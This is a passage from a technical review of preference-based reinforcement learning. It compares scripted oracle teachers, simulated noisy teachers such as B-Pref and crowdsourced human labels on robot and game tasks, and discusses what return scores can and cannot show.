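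Recordings tend to be longer when the agent does well. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so falling takes an offline agent outside the data, and an agent that stays within the data has to keep hopping. Episode endings can similarly teach an online agent to balance without an informative reward. In a grid world where the agent had to reach a key and avoid lava, recordings ended early when it touched lava. An offline agent reached the key with each of the three false rewards, while an imitation-learning agent failed.

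Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent performs well if either the reward is correct or the data are biased towards good behaviour. If the data instead favour behaviour the user does not want, the agent may not learn what the user wants even from the correct reward.

These results show that a learned reward can nearly match the true reward's score while carrying little information about the task. Suppose the true reward gives a score of 100, a learned reward 97 and a reward of all zeros 95. The normalised return is 0.97, but 95 of the 97 points can be earned without any information about the task. The learned reward recovered only 2 of the 5 points that depend on the reward. Li and colleagues recommend training with false rewards as well as the true one to detect such cases. The comparison with binary labels did not do this, so its matches on medium-expert data are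 weak evidence. Its large losses in return on replay data are more informative because they show that the reward mattered there.

Whether the reward matters also depends on the algorithm. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, the Hopper replay data looked insensitive to the reward, with a return of 1,045.6 for the true rewards and 1,127.4 for a constant reward. The binary-label experiments used other algorithms, and on Hopper replay data, training on the true rewards scored more than 65 points higher than training on binary labels. An algorithm that makes poor use of the true reward can make a dataset look as if it needs no reward, so screening a dataset with only one algorithm is not enough.

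A stronger test is to learn different behaviours from the same recordings. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random trajectories of a cart with a pole attached, each 200 steps long, and used preferences to learn separate rewards for balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise and spinning it anticlockwise. The balancing agent kept the pole up for 111 steps on average, against 23 in the recordings. The clockwise agent spun it clockwise for 128 steps instead of 71, and the anticlockwise agent spun it anticlockwise for 190 instead of 72. Imitation and survival alone would have produced the same agent in all three cases, so the differences must come from the preferences.

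### Where the labels stop mattering to the grade

When the controls are in place, the gap between the two agents shows how much performance is lost by replacing a known reward with one fitted to a limited number of comparisons, which helps in choosing between algorithms. It also separates errors that more labels might fix, like those of the robots with 350 labels, from errors that persist with 52,326 labels.

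The gap doesn't measure whether a person would have given the same labels. Suppose someone reversed the main term in HalfCheetah's environment reward so that running backwards earned the points. The oracle would prefer backward running, the learned reward would be trained on those preferences, and the agent would score well for running backwards. If that is about as easy to learn as running forwards, the normalised return would hardly change, even though the agent now does the opposite of what a user wanted. The same problem arises when the environment reward differs more subtly from a person's wishes, for example by favouring a gait that covers ground quickly but looks dangerous. An experimenter can detect such differences only by changing the teacher or the grader.

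## Simulation experiments with imperfect teachers

Researchers usually simulate an imperfect teacher by adding human failings to the oracle. B-Pref, by Lee and colleagues, provides a standard way to do this. Its simulated teacher judges clips by the environment reward, as the oracle does, but five settings can make it err, give more weight to the end of a clip or decline to choose. Many later experiments reuse these settings or replace the ones that seem unrealistic.

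### The B-Pref teacher, rule by rule

For each pair of segments, the program follows four steps:

1. It adds up the environment reward over each segment. If neither total reaches the skip threshold, it returns no label, like a person who sees nothing worth judging in either clip.
2. If the two totals differ by less than the tie threshold, it returns "equally good".
3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random from a modified Bradley-Terry formula.
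4. It reverses that preference with probability $\epsilon$, like a person who presses the wrong button.

The formula in the third step has two extra parameters:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\beta\,[R_\gamma(B) - R_\gamma(A)]\big)}, \qquad R_\gamma(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The rationality constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity it becomes the oracle. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of earlier steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a segment of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about two thirds of the weight.

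Lee and colleagues tested $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, changing one setting at a time. The table applies each rule to the two walking robots from the earlier example, where the rewards were 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0 in segment A and 0.0, 0.5 and 0.9 in segment B.

| Teacher | Setting | Label for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | A, by 1.5 to 1.4 |
| Stochastic | $\beta = 1$ | A about 52% of the time |
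| Short-sighted | $\gamma = 0.9$ | B, by 1.35 to 1.26 |
| Mistaken | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | A 90% of the time |
| Declares ties | tie threshold 0.2 | Tie |
| Skips | skip threshold 0.2 | A, because both totals exceed 0.2 |

A person may well have several of these failings at once. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five to every query and gives each simulated user its own utility function. A stochastic, short-sighted and mistaken teacher would pick A from the pair above about 48 per cent of the time.

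The effect of setting $\beta = 1$ depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies, which the task's designer chose. If the designer made every reward ten times larger, the oracle's labels and the best policy would stay the same, but the stochastic teacher would pick A 73 per cent of the time instead of 52.

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem for ties and skips by linking the thresholds to the agent's performance. Both thresholds equal 10 per cent of the agent's current average total reward over a stretch as long as the clip. If that average is 1.45 over three steps, the threshold is 0.145, so the robots above would still tie. Early in training, however, the agent gets almost no reward, so the threshold is close to zero. The teacher then ranks two failures by tiny differences in reward, the kind of comparison that Tu and colleagues thought a person could hardly make.

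### Missing labels and wrong labels

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that trains the policy with a newer algorithm. The tasks were controlling the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Quadruped, and using a robot arm to press a button and to sweep an object into a hole. They ran each combination ten times and reported the results in plots, not tables.

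Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle and with the teachers that declared ties or skipped pairs, but often did badly with the mistaken and stochastic teachers. On Quadruped, one of the harder tasks, agents did better with ties or skips than with the oracle's perfect labels. Lee and colleagues do not comment on the results with the short-sighted teacher.

The loss function suggests why a tie can be more useful than a correct answer. An oracle's label pushes the learner to widen the gap between the two predicted totals without limit, even when the true totals differ by only 0.1. A tie label has its lowest loss at a gap of zero, which is only 0.1 from the truth. Ties therefore carry some information about the size of a difference, which an oracle's choices do not. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, but in their tests on Quadruped, choosing uncertain pairs beat random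 choice and also produced more ties.

To protect the learner from the teacher's mistakes, Lee and colleagues softened the labels, giving the preferred segment a weight of 0.95 instead of 1 and the other 0.05 instead of 0. With 500 labels from the mistaken teacher on Walker, this helped only marginally.

In their study of feature-dependent noise, Li and colleagues report how much random labeling mistakes can lower PEBBLE's return. They trained PEBBLE five times per setting, with 1,000 labels on Walker and HalfCheetah and 4,000 on Quadruped, and reversed a fixed share of the labels at random. The table gives the average final return.

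| Labels reversed | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 864 | 635 | 268 |
| 20% | 563 | 584 | 175 |
| 30% | 535 | 466 | 130 |
| 40% | 127 | 234 | 98 |

Raising the teacher's error rate from 10 to 20 per cent reduced the Walker agent's return by about a third and the HalfCheetah agent's by less than a tenth, so one task is not enough to judge how much error an algorithm tolerates.

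### Errors on close calls and errors anywhere

The stochastic teacher errs mostly when two segments are nearly equal, while the mistaken teacher errs as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. Cao and colleagues used both, with mistake rates of 10 and 15 per cent, and point out that no reward function can explain the mistaken teacher's labels.

Suppose segment A is far better than B, B is far better than C, and the teacher errs on 10 per cent of comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90 per cent preference corresponds to a gap of $\log 9$, about 2.2. The learner would infer a gap of 2.2 between A and B and between B and C, and so 4.4 between A and C. That predicts errors on about 1 per cent of comparisons between A and C, but the teacher errs on 10 per cent of those too. The stochastic teacher creates no such conflict, because the learner fits the same formula that generated the teacher's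 errors.

Label errors on easy pairs also change the reward model more, because the gradient $P - y$ is largest when a label contradicts a confident prediction. Reversing the label on an even pair matters less, because the two segments are worth nearly the same.

Metz and colleagues also made errors cluster on close comparisons, but by adding random noise to the reward underlying the feedback and computing the comparisons from the noisy values. The noise therefore mainly reversed pairs with similar rewards. On HalfCheetah, moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agent even though it made the reward model less accurate, especially when the feedback consisted of corrected behaviour. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise worked like softened labels and made the model learn mainly from pairs that clearly differed. This conjecture does not fit well with the marginal gain that Lee and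 colleagues got from softening labels directly.

### Errors that depend on the behaviour

Li and colleagues went further and let the chance of an error depend on what the segments contain. Their teacher starts from the oracle's choice and reverses it with a probability $N(A, B)$ that is a function of the pair. They built several versions of this function:

- similarity noise, which reverses labels on pairs whose states and actions are close together
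- magnitude noise, which depends on how much the two segments differ in a feature such as the force at the joints
- uncertainty noise, which reverses the pairs to which the learner's current reward model gives the most similar totals
- hybrid noise, which combines uncertainty with similarity or magnitude

They tested these on RIME, a 2024 method designed to resist wrong labels. RIME accepts labels that agree with the reward model's predictions and treats strong disagreement as a sign of error. This can catch a random mistake on an easy pair. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, a correct label adds 0.01 to the loss and a reversed one adds 4.6. On an evenly matched pair, where the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, either label adds 0.69, so the filter can't distinguish a correct label from a reversed one. With uncertainty noise, all the wrong labels fall on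 such pairs.

The table compares RIME with PEBBLE, which has no filter, on HalfCheetah.

| Which labels the teacher reverses | RIME, 20% reversed | PEBBLE, 20% reversed | RIME, 40% reversed | PEBBLE, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 555 | 584 | 309 | 234 |
| Similar pairs | 568 | 539 | 270 | 231 |
| Pairs chosen by magnitude | 594 | 534 | 114 | 135 |
| Uncertain pairs | 455 | 488 | 2 | 188 |
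| Similar and uncertain pairs | 508 | 634 | 0 | 280 |

With 40 per cent of labels reversed, RIME learned nothing from the last two teachers, while PEBBLE still learned something. Li and colleagues conclude that a method without a filter can beat a noise-robust one in most settings. Their tables support this for HalfCheetah, where PEBBLE had the higher average return in 18 of 28 settings with feature-dependent noise, but not for Walker (8 of 28) or Quadruped (4 of 28). The filter is therefore useful but unreliable. SURF often did worst, probably because its pseudo-labels copy errors from a reward model trained on wrong labels.

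Which pairs are mislabelled can matter as much as how many. At high error rates, similarity noise was often easier to handle than random noise. On Walker, with 40 per cent of labels reversed, RIME scored 360 under similarity noise and 120 under random noise. Li and colleagues also used vision-language models as teachers. The smallest one mislabelled 45.8 per cent of pairs in a pole-balancing task, mostly pairs of images that looked almost alike. Its agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was reversed at random. The two larger models made far fewer errors, but their agents did worse than agents trained with equally frequent random errors, though this comparison rests on a single run for each model.

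These teachers make more mistakes than a confused person would. Someone who cannot tell two clips apart is right about half the time, but the uncertainty teacher mislabels every pair it selects. A person would have to guess on 80 per cent of the pairs to get 40 per cent of the labels wrong. The teacher's errors also depend on the learner's uncertainty, which assumes that pairs that are hard for the model are also hard for people. Li and colleagues leave the question of how often people make such errors to future user studies.

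### Teachers of differing reliability

Labels often come from several people, and some may be more reliable than others. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, simulated this with teachers whose rationality constant is 1, 0 or −1. A teacher at 0 guesses, and a teacher at −1 tends to prefer the worse segment. The method learns a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each teacher $k$ together with the reward, using

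$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\alpha_k\,[\hat R(A) - \hat R(B)]\big)}$$

Training raises a teacher's trust value if the teacher's labels agree with the learned reward. If the labels are unrelated to the reward, the value tends towards zero and the labels lose their influence. If they consistently contradict the reward, the value becomes negative, which reverses the labels and makes them useful.

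In the main experiments, four teachers each labelled different pairs. With three reliable teachers and one contrary one, the method swept an object into a hole in about 85 per cent of attempts, RIME succeeded about half as often, and PEBBLE hardly ever did. An agent trained on the environment reward always succeeded. When the fourth teacher guessed instead, every method learned and the gap narrowed.

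The new method does better because it uses information about which labels came from the same teacher. For a learner that ignores this information, one teacher in four who always gives the opposite label has the same effect as reversing a random 25 per cent of the labels, and one who guesses has the same effect as reversing 12.5 per cent.

That knowledge leaves the sign of the reward ambiguous. If the learner reverses the sign of the reward and of every trust value, the formula gives the same probabilities, so the labels fit a reward for the opposite behaviour equally well. Hosseini and colleagues start the reward at zero and give all teachers equal trust, so that the majority decides the direction. In synthetic tests with ten teachers, this recovered the right direction about 99 per cent of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered contrary ones, but never when there were one reliable teacher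 and three contrary ones.

A single number per teacher measures how faithfully someone follows the shared reward, so it cannot represent a person who agrees with the reward about falls but prefers a slow, smooth gait to a fast one. Such a person would look partly reliable, and the method would reduce the weight of all their labels, including those about falls.

### Yes-or-no labels

In some interfaces, the user sees one clip and labels it good or bad. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* adapts the B-Pref rules to this case. Each simulated user scores a clip between 0 and 1 as a weighted mix of three qualities, such as stability, energy use and regularity of gait, and labels it good if the score exceeds 0.5.

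The adapted rules compare a clip's score with this cut-off instead of with a second clip's score. A stochastic user is more likely to call a clip good the further its score is above 0.5, a short-sighted user gives more weight to the end of the clip, and a mistaken user sometimes reverses the answer. A user who declares ties gives half a point to clips near the cut-off. The skip rule changes most, because it drops labels at random instead of poor clips. The program picks one of the five rules for each label. The mild setting altered 16 per cent of labels and the stronger one 28 per cent.

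This transfer changes what the parameters mean. Scores are never more than 0.5 from the cut-off, so with $\beta = 1$ a stochastic user labels even a perfect clip good only 62 per cent of the time. In B-Pref, which sums rewards over 25 or 50 steps, the same $\beta$ can produce a teacher that makes almost no errors.

With 30 simulated users, learning one reward for each group of similar users generally worked better than learning one for everybody or one per person. This largely held at both noise levels. Pooling labels averages out errors that differ from person to person, but the experiment cannot show what would happen if everyone in a group made the same error.

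### Errors around an unchanged aim

Random slips average out over many labels, but a person with a different aim gives the same answer however often they are asked.

*ABC-Align* (2026) separates random noise from systematic bias in a small synthetic test. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, with weights $w^*$. An ordinary annotator judges by this reward plus random noise. A biased teacher uses the weights $w^* + \mu v$, where $v$ is a random direction and $\mu$ sets the size of the bias. The length of $w^*$ is typically about 4.5, so a bias of $\mu = 4.5$ turns the teacher's weights by roughly 45 degrees and reverses about a quarter of the labels, even though the teacher always labels according to its own weights. A learner that fits these labels perfectly will learn the wrong reward, and more labels from this teacher would only increase its confidence in that reward.

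Nearly all the imperfect teachers in the robot experiments lack this kind of bias. They distort the answer that the environment reward would give, and the experimenter then grades the agent by the undistorted reward. The short-sighted teacher is a partial exception because it consistently prefers segments that end well, but on tasks such as steady walking, the end of a segment usually resembles the rest. The users with weighted qualities have aims of their own, but the experimenter uses the same formula to label the segments and grade the result. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes a similar assumption for language models. It treats a wrong label as a correct intention that outside factors have corrupted, with a probability that depends on the content of the two responses.

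These experiments therefore support conclusions about algorithms more than about people. They show that PEBBLE can lose much of its performance when a fifth of its labels are wrong, and that a filter designed for random errors can fail when the errors fall on uncertain pairs. They do not show how algorithms would rank with human labels, because the ranking of RIME and PEBBLE changes with the task and the type of error.

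The parameters are also chosen rather than measured. Lee and colleagues say that possibly none of their teachers matches real behaviour exactly, and Metz and colleagues want noise models fitted to data from human experiments. Even a plausible value can mislead. *ABC-Align* adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and describes about 30 per cent of pairs as ambiguous, but rewards in that test typically differ by about 6, so the noise would reverse only about one label in 40. To set such values realistically, an experimenter needs to know how often people declare ties, how often they agree with each other, and on which pairs they disagree with the environment reward.

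## Comparisons with real people

The simulated teachers in the previous section declare ties and make mistakes at invented rates. Finding the real rates requires showing people the clips. The most direct test is to give the same task to people and to an oracle teacher, train one agent on each set of labels and compare the results. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, ran this test with enough people to measure how often they agree with each other and with the environment reward.

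### Fifty people for every pair

The test used Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand, walk or run. For each task, Metcalf and colleagues trained one agent on the environment reward, one on a reward learned from oracle labels and one on a reward learned from human labels. All agents trained for 500,000 steps with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Each learned reward was trained on 1,000 labelled pairs, added in ten rounds of 100 between step 10,000 and step 190,000, and did not change for the remaining 310,000 steps.

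Fifty people on a crowdsourcing platform judged each pair. They read a description of the task, watched the two clips side by side, and answered that one was better, that both were equally good, or that they could not tell. The majority answer became the label. If the majority could not tell, the experimenters discarded the pair, which happened to at most 27 of the 200 pairs in a round. They then drew 100 of the remaining pairs at random, and repeated the draw ten times to see how much the choice of pairs mattered.

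The 2,033 people gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 in total. At the three to five seconds per pair that Christiano and colleagues reported for their contractors, this would take between 230 and 390 hours of human time, which an oracle avoids.

Metcalf and colleagues graded every agent by the environment reward and reported a normalised return. Their version divides the agent's reward at each point in training by that of the directly trained agent at the same point, then averages the ratios. A score of 1 early in training therefore means only that the agent earned as much reward as a directly trained agent that was also early in its training.

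### The first round of labels

The agents received no information about their task during the first 10,000 steps, so they all behaved the same way. The first round of clips was therefore the same for every task and both teachers, and only the labels differed. The table shows how often the crowd and the oracle gave a pair the same label, and the normalised returns after another 20,000 steps of training.

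| Task | Same label from crowd and oracle | Return with human labels | Return with oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Human labels produced the better agent on all three tasks. The crowd and the oracle disagreed most about running, yet the two running agents performed almost equally well. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that agents can perform similarly even when their labels do not closely agree. The running result is weak evidence for this, because running is hard to learn even from the environment reward. After 30,000 steps, the agent in the denominator of the performance ratio had probably learned little, so almost any labels might have produced a ratio near 1.

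Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early human advantage to ties. The first clips show a robot moving more or less at random. The crowd judged a minority of the pairs equally good. The oracle never declared a tie, because two sums of rewards are almost never exactly equal. This fits the results of Lee and colleagues on Quadruped, where a teacher that declared ties also beat the oracle. Metcalf and colleagues did not give the oracle a tie rule to test this explanation.

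Ties also lower the agreement figures, because an oracle that always picks a winner cannot match a human tie. If the crowd had tied on one pair in five, an oracle that agreed with the crowd on every other pair would still have matched only 80 per cent of the labels.

Tu and colleagues argued that people can hardly compare two early failures, and the individual answers collected by Metcalf and colleagues support this. In the first round, agreement among the 50 participants was about 0.1 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The majority answer can still be reliable. If each person independently picked the better clip 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 50 would pick it about nine times in ten. The early human advantage therefore depends on combining many people's answers, and a single user teaching a robot at home might give much worse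 labels at this stage.

### After the last round

The early advantage did not last. This table gives the average normalised return during and after the period when the agents received labels.

| Task | Human labels, up to step 190,000 | Oracle labels, up to step 190,000 | Human labels, afterwards | Oracle labels, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
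| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on human labels and agents trained on oracle labels performed almost identically on average while labels were still arriving. After the labels stopped, the agents trained on oracle labels performed better on every task. The gap was largest on standing, the easiest task, where the agent trained on human labels hardly improved.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people cannot guide an agent as precisely as an oracle once the agent's behaviour is close to the target. The label comparisons only partly support this. On the walking task, the crowd and the oracle agreed less in the last two rounds, at about the time the agents' scores began to diverge. On the standing and running tasks, they agreed slightly more in those rounds, although standing had by far the largest performance gap.

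Two other factors may have contributed to the gap. After the first round, each agent produced its own clips, so the crowd and the oracle judged different behaviour. The gap also opened just when the learned reward stopped changing. As in the experiments of Tien and colleagues, an agent that keeps training on a fixed reward can exploit errors that new labels would have corrected. The human labels seem to have left more of these errors, but without an eleventh round we cannot know how quickly further labels would have removed them.

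### Labels that people agree on

Agreement among the participants rose during training from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, which is conventionally considered moderate. The human labels were therefore most consistent just before the agents trained on them fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues say that labelling becomes harder for people as the agent improves, but also that the rise in agreement suggests the comparisons become easier. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, but both could be true if people increasingly agreed on a standard that differs from the environment reward.

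Metcalf and colleagues tested whether keeping only the pairs on which people agree gives better labels. Using the first round of labels, they trained new agents on 100 pairs chosen in three ways and measured the agents' normalised returns.

| Task | Random choice | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Run | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

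Agents trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement performed worst, as one would expect. But on two tasks, agents trained on the pairs with the highest agreement did clearly worse than agents trained on randomly selected pairs, and on running their advantage was within the variation between runs. Only 173 pairs were available, so the highest and lowest hundred shared 27 pairs, which makes the contrast between them somewhat less clear.

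A likely reason is that people agree most on easy pairs. If one robot is upright and the other is lying on its back, nearly everyone gives the same answer, and the reward model may soon predict it too. After that, the pair has almost no effect on training. A random selection also includes close calls and ties, which train the model to give two clips similar scores when it should. This test covered only the first round, so filtering might still help later, when the clips differ in other ways.

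### Grading people by the oracle's standard

All of these returns come from the environment reward, which also produced the oracle's labels. The agents trained on human labels were therefore evaluated by a standard that their labelers did not set. If people preferred a way of standing that the environment reward scores poorly, an agent that learned it perfectly would get a low return. The score of 0.61 on standing could reflect careless labels, a poorly fitted reward model or a real difference in preference, and the return alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

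Metcalf and colleagues point out that the "walk" people taught the robot in the walking task was actually a run, because both feet are off the ground in one frame. In the video of the running agent, it is hard to tell whether both feet ever leave the ground together, so the two gaits may even be swapped.

The labellers may simply have been following their instructions. Metcalf and colleagues took the wording for the walking task from Christiano and colleagues, whose instructions for this robot, like those for Hopper, put movement to the right first and height second. The instructions don't require the robot to keep a foot on the ground, so a careful labeller would always prefer a fast run to a slow walk. Collecting more labels would only reinforce running unless the instructions specified walking.

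The experimenters could have tested whether the human-taught agents were worse or only different by showing videos of the finished agents to new participants and asking which agents stood, walked or ran better. Without that comparison, the late gap is an upper estimate of how much the human labels fell short of the oracle's, since some of it may come from human preferences that the environment reward does not reflect.

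The study also tested only one learning method, so it shows how closely results with human labels follow those with oracle labels for that method, but not whether several methods would rank in the same order under both kinds of label. Metcalf and colleagues consider oracles good enough for developing methods and testing their components, but warn that results from the end of training may not carry over to people.

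### When human labels beat the oracle

Christiano and colleagues had compared human and oracle labels in 2017, with far fewer people and on many more tasks. On the simulated robots, 700 human labels did about as well as 350 to 700 oracle labels, depending on the task. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels did as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300.

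These figures are rough because each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the oracle results average five runs on the robots and three on the games. One of the researchers provided the labels for two of the robots, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the shortfall. People make mistakes, different contractors working on the same run may judge differently, and contractors work at an uneven pace, which can concentrate the labels on a narrow range of behaviour. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, learning was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. The simulated teachers in B-Pref can err, forget or decline to answer, but they always answer on time, so they cannot reproduce failures caused by an uneven pace.

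In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate. An oracle avoids this problem because it adds up the points instead of interpreting what is on the screen.

On two tasks, human labels worked better than the program's. On Ant, a four-legged robot, they clearly outperformed the same number of oracle labels. The contractors' instructions gave priority to the robot standing upright, which was useful reward shaping. The environment reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels even beat the one trained directly on the environment reward. The labellers tended to credit any progress towards passing a car, which helped because the agent rarely passed one by chance. DQN, a different reinforcement learning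 algorithm, reached similar scores from the game's own reward, so human labels were not necessary to reach them.

These wins are stronger evidence than the losses. The environment reward graded every agent, so a loss may reflect a human preference that differs from the reward. That cannot explain a win, because the human-taught agent scored higher on the environment reward itself. But the wins do not show that the contractors knew more than the people who wrote the rewards. On Ant, the researchers put the useful hint into the instructions, and they could have given the upright bonus more weight in the reward instead.

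### Which scoring rule predicts people's choices

Part of the disagreement between people and an oracle may come from how the oracle adds up rewards. Knox and colleagues tested this on a delivery task in a grid world. They trained participants on the task, collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people, and compared how well partial return and regret (the shortfall from optimal decisions) predicted those preferences.

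They scored predictions by the cross-entropy loss from the first section, averaged over preferences, where lower is better. Guessing 50 per cent for every pair gives a loss of 0.69, while partial return gave 0.62 and regret 0.57. The exponential of the negative loss gives the typical probability assigned to the answer people actually gave, which is 0.50 for guessing, 0.54 for partial return and 0.57 for regret.

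Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did, reducing the loss from guessing by 0.12 rather than 0.07. Neither rule predicted them well, but this need not mean that both are wrong, because people's inconsistency also limits how low the loss can go. If people chose the better segment 80 per cent of the time and nothing could predict their mistakes, even a perfect model would have a loss of about 0.50. Without asking people the same question twice, it is hard to know how much of the remaining loss a better rule could remove.

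Knox and colleagues also learned rewards from the human preferences under each assumption and trained policies on those rewards. The policies learned under the regret assumption tended to perform better. The task suits that assumption because participants had been trained and could tell a good route from a poor one. The result is therefore weaker evidence about tasks that the labellers don't understand. It does suggest that a standard oracle differs systematically from people, a difference that random errors like B-Pref's cannot reproduce.

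### Checking results from simulation against people

Researchers mostly use simulated teachers to choose between algorithms, so it is useful to check whether the algorithm that performs best in simulation also performs best with people. Muslimani and Taylor found that such checks are rare. Of the studies they surveyed that involved outside participants, only 41 per cent included non-experts, and none described its participants in enough detail to show whom the results might apply to.

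They then tested their own method, which pretrains the reward model on random behaviour. In simulation, they added it to four existing algorithms on nine tasks. It significantly improved either the final score or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and never significantly worsened either. They also recruited 16 people to teach two agents to swing up a pole and balance it. Seven people gave 40 labels each on the simpler version of the task, and 12 gave 48 each on a version where the pole stands on a moving cart, with three people doing both.

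Each participant labelled clips for PEBBLE with and without the pretraining. The pretrained version did significantly better on both tasks, in either final performance or speed of learning, and on the cart task it performed about equally well with human and simulated teachers. The two algorithms therefore ranked in the same order with human teachers as with simulated ones. Muslimani and Taylor chose these easy tasks because they need few labels.

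The participants also watched examples of success and failure, and received instructions for ranking partial successes. Under these instructions, a pole that swings higher is better, and a pole that barely moves is worse than one that balances and then falls but usually better than one that spins in full circles. People who follow such rules will give labels close to an oracle's, so the agreement between human and simulated results partly reflects the instructions.

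Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences between groups of participants, which they consider encouraging for use by non-experts. With so few participants, the test could have missed large differences. On the simpler task, agents taught by computer scientists averaged 642 and agents taught by others averaged 328, but the scores varied so much that the difference was not significant.

Luu and colleagues compared human teachers with a scripted oracle in offline learning, again using their video model to extend the labels from ten pairs to thousands of unlabelled ones. Four people with no background in robotics labelled the clips of a robot arm, and the labels for the walking and hopping robots came from an earlier public collection. The last column of the table gives the score of an agent trained on the same recordings with every reward set to zero. Scores for the arm are success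 rates in per cent, and for the other robots 100 means expert performance.

| Recordings | Scripted teacher | Human teacher | All rewards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Arm, open door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Arm, open drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Arm, slide plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
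| Arm, sweep into hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The averages, 78.6 and 75.5, are close, and most of the gap comes from the medium-expert recordings of Walker2d. Without that dataset, the averages would be 73.7 and 72.9. On the Walker2d recordings, the agent trained on human labels scored about 10 points lower than the agent whose rewards were all zero, although scores varied by about 7 points between runs for both agents. Imitation alone works well on such recordings, so training with a slightly wrong reward can give a worse result than training with no reward.

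On the arm tasks, by contrast, labels from people and from the script led to almost the same results, and both did better than zero rewards. Perhaps this is because seeing whether a door is open is easier than judging which of two imperfect gaits is better. The method may also hide differences between the teachers, because each supplied only ten labels and the same video model produced the rest.

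Luu and colleagues also tried their method on a real robot arm, where no environment reward existed. A person labelled five pairs for one task and ten for the other, and the method labelled thousands more. With five labels, the robot lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 for a reward learned from the five labels alone and 2 for imitation of the recordings. With ten labels, it opened a drawer in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 for the reward learned from labels alone and 4 for imitation. Ten attempts are few, but counting visible successes avoids grading people by an oracle's reward.

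### When people want something the reward does not

An oracle is a poor substitute for a person who wants behaviour that the environment reward does not favour. Christiano and colleagues gave an Enduro agent about 1,300 labels that favoured driving level with other cars over passing them or falling behind. The agent learned to stay almost exactly even with them for much of the time, although changes in the background confused it. The game rewards passing, so this agent would have scored poorly under the environment reward. In a similar test, 800 labels taught the running robot Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg.

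In those examples, the person deliberately rejected the built-in aim. A mismatch can also occur when somebody writes a reward for exactly the behaviour they want. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*) trained a simulated drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their handwritten reward increased with speed along a target circle and penalised jerky commands and leaving the circle's plane. They then asked a person to compare 1.25-second clips and checked how often the person's answers matched the reward.

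The annotator saw 1,064 pairs of clips and answered "I can't tell" on 64. Of the other 1,000, the annotator preferred the clip with the higher handwritten reward in 561, preferred the other clip in 363, and declared a tie in 76. Excluding ties, the annotator's choices matched the reward 60.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. The annotator had designed the reward, so unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues conclude that handwritten rewards miss qualities such as smoothness, timing and visual impression, which observers judge as a whole.

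Tu and colleagues found nearly the same rate of agreement, 58.2 per cent, between a language model's labels and an oracle's. They attributed the disagreement to the model's mistakes, whereas Merk and colleagues attributed it to a fault in the reward. The agreement rate is not enough to choose between these readings, because it does not show which side was wrong on any given pair.

Factors other than taste also affect the 60.7 per cent figure. People can see a drone's path but not the speed of its rotation commands or the energy it uses, so the penalty for jerky commands depends partly on things the annotator couldn't see. What people can see depends on the camera angle. The program chose some of the pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, and such pairs are likely to be harder than average to judge. Nobody measured how often the annotator would give the same answer twice, and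 Merk and colleagues leave comparisons between several independent annotators to future work.

Despite the disagreement, agents trained on the handwritten reward, on synthetic labels and on human labels all flew loops on a real drone without further training. Two teachers can therefore disagree about many short clips and still teach the same manoeuvre, perhaps because they agree on what a loop is and differ mostly on how to fly one well.

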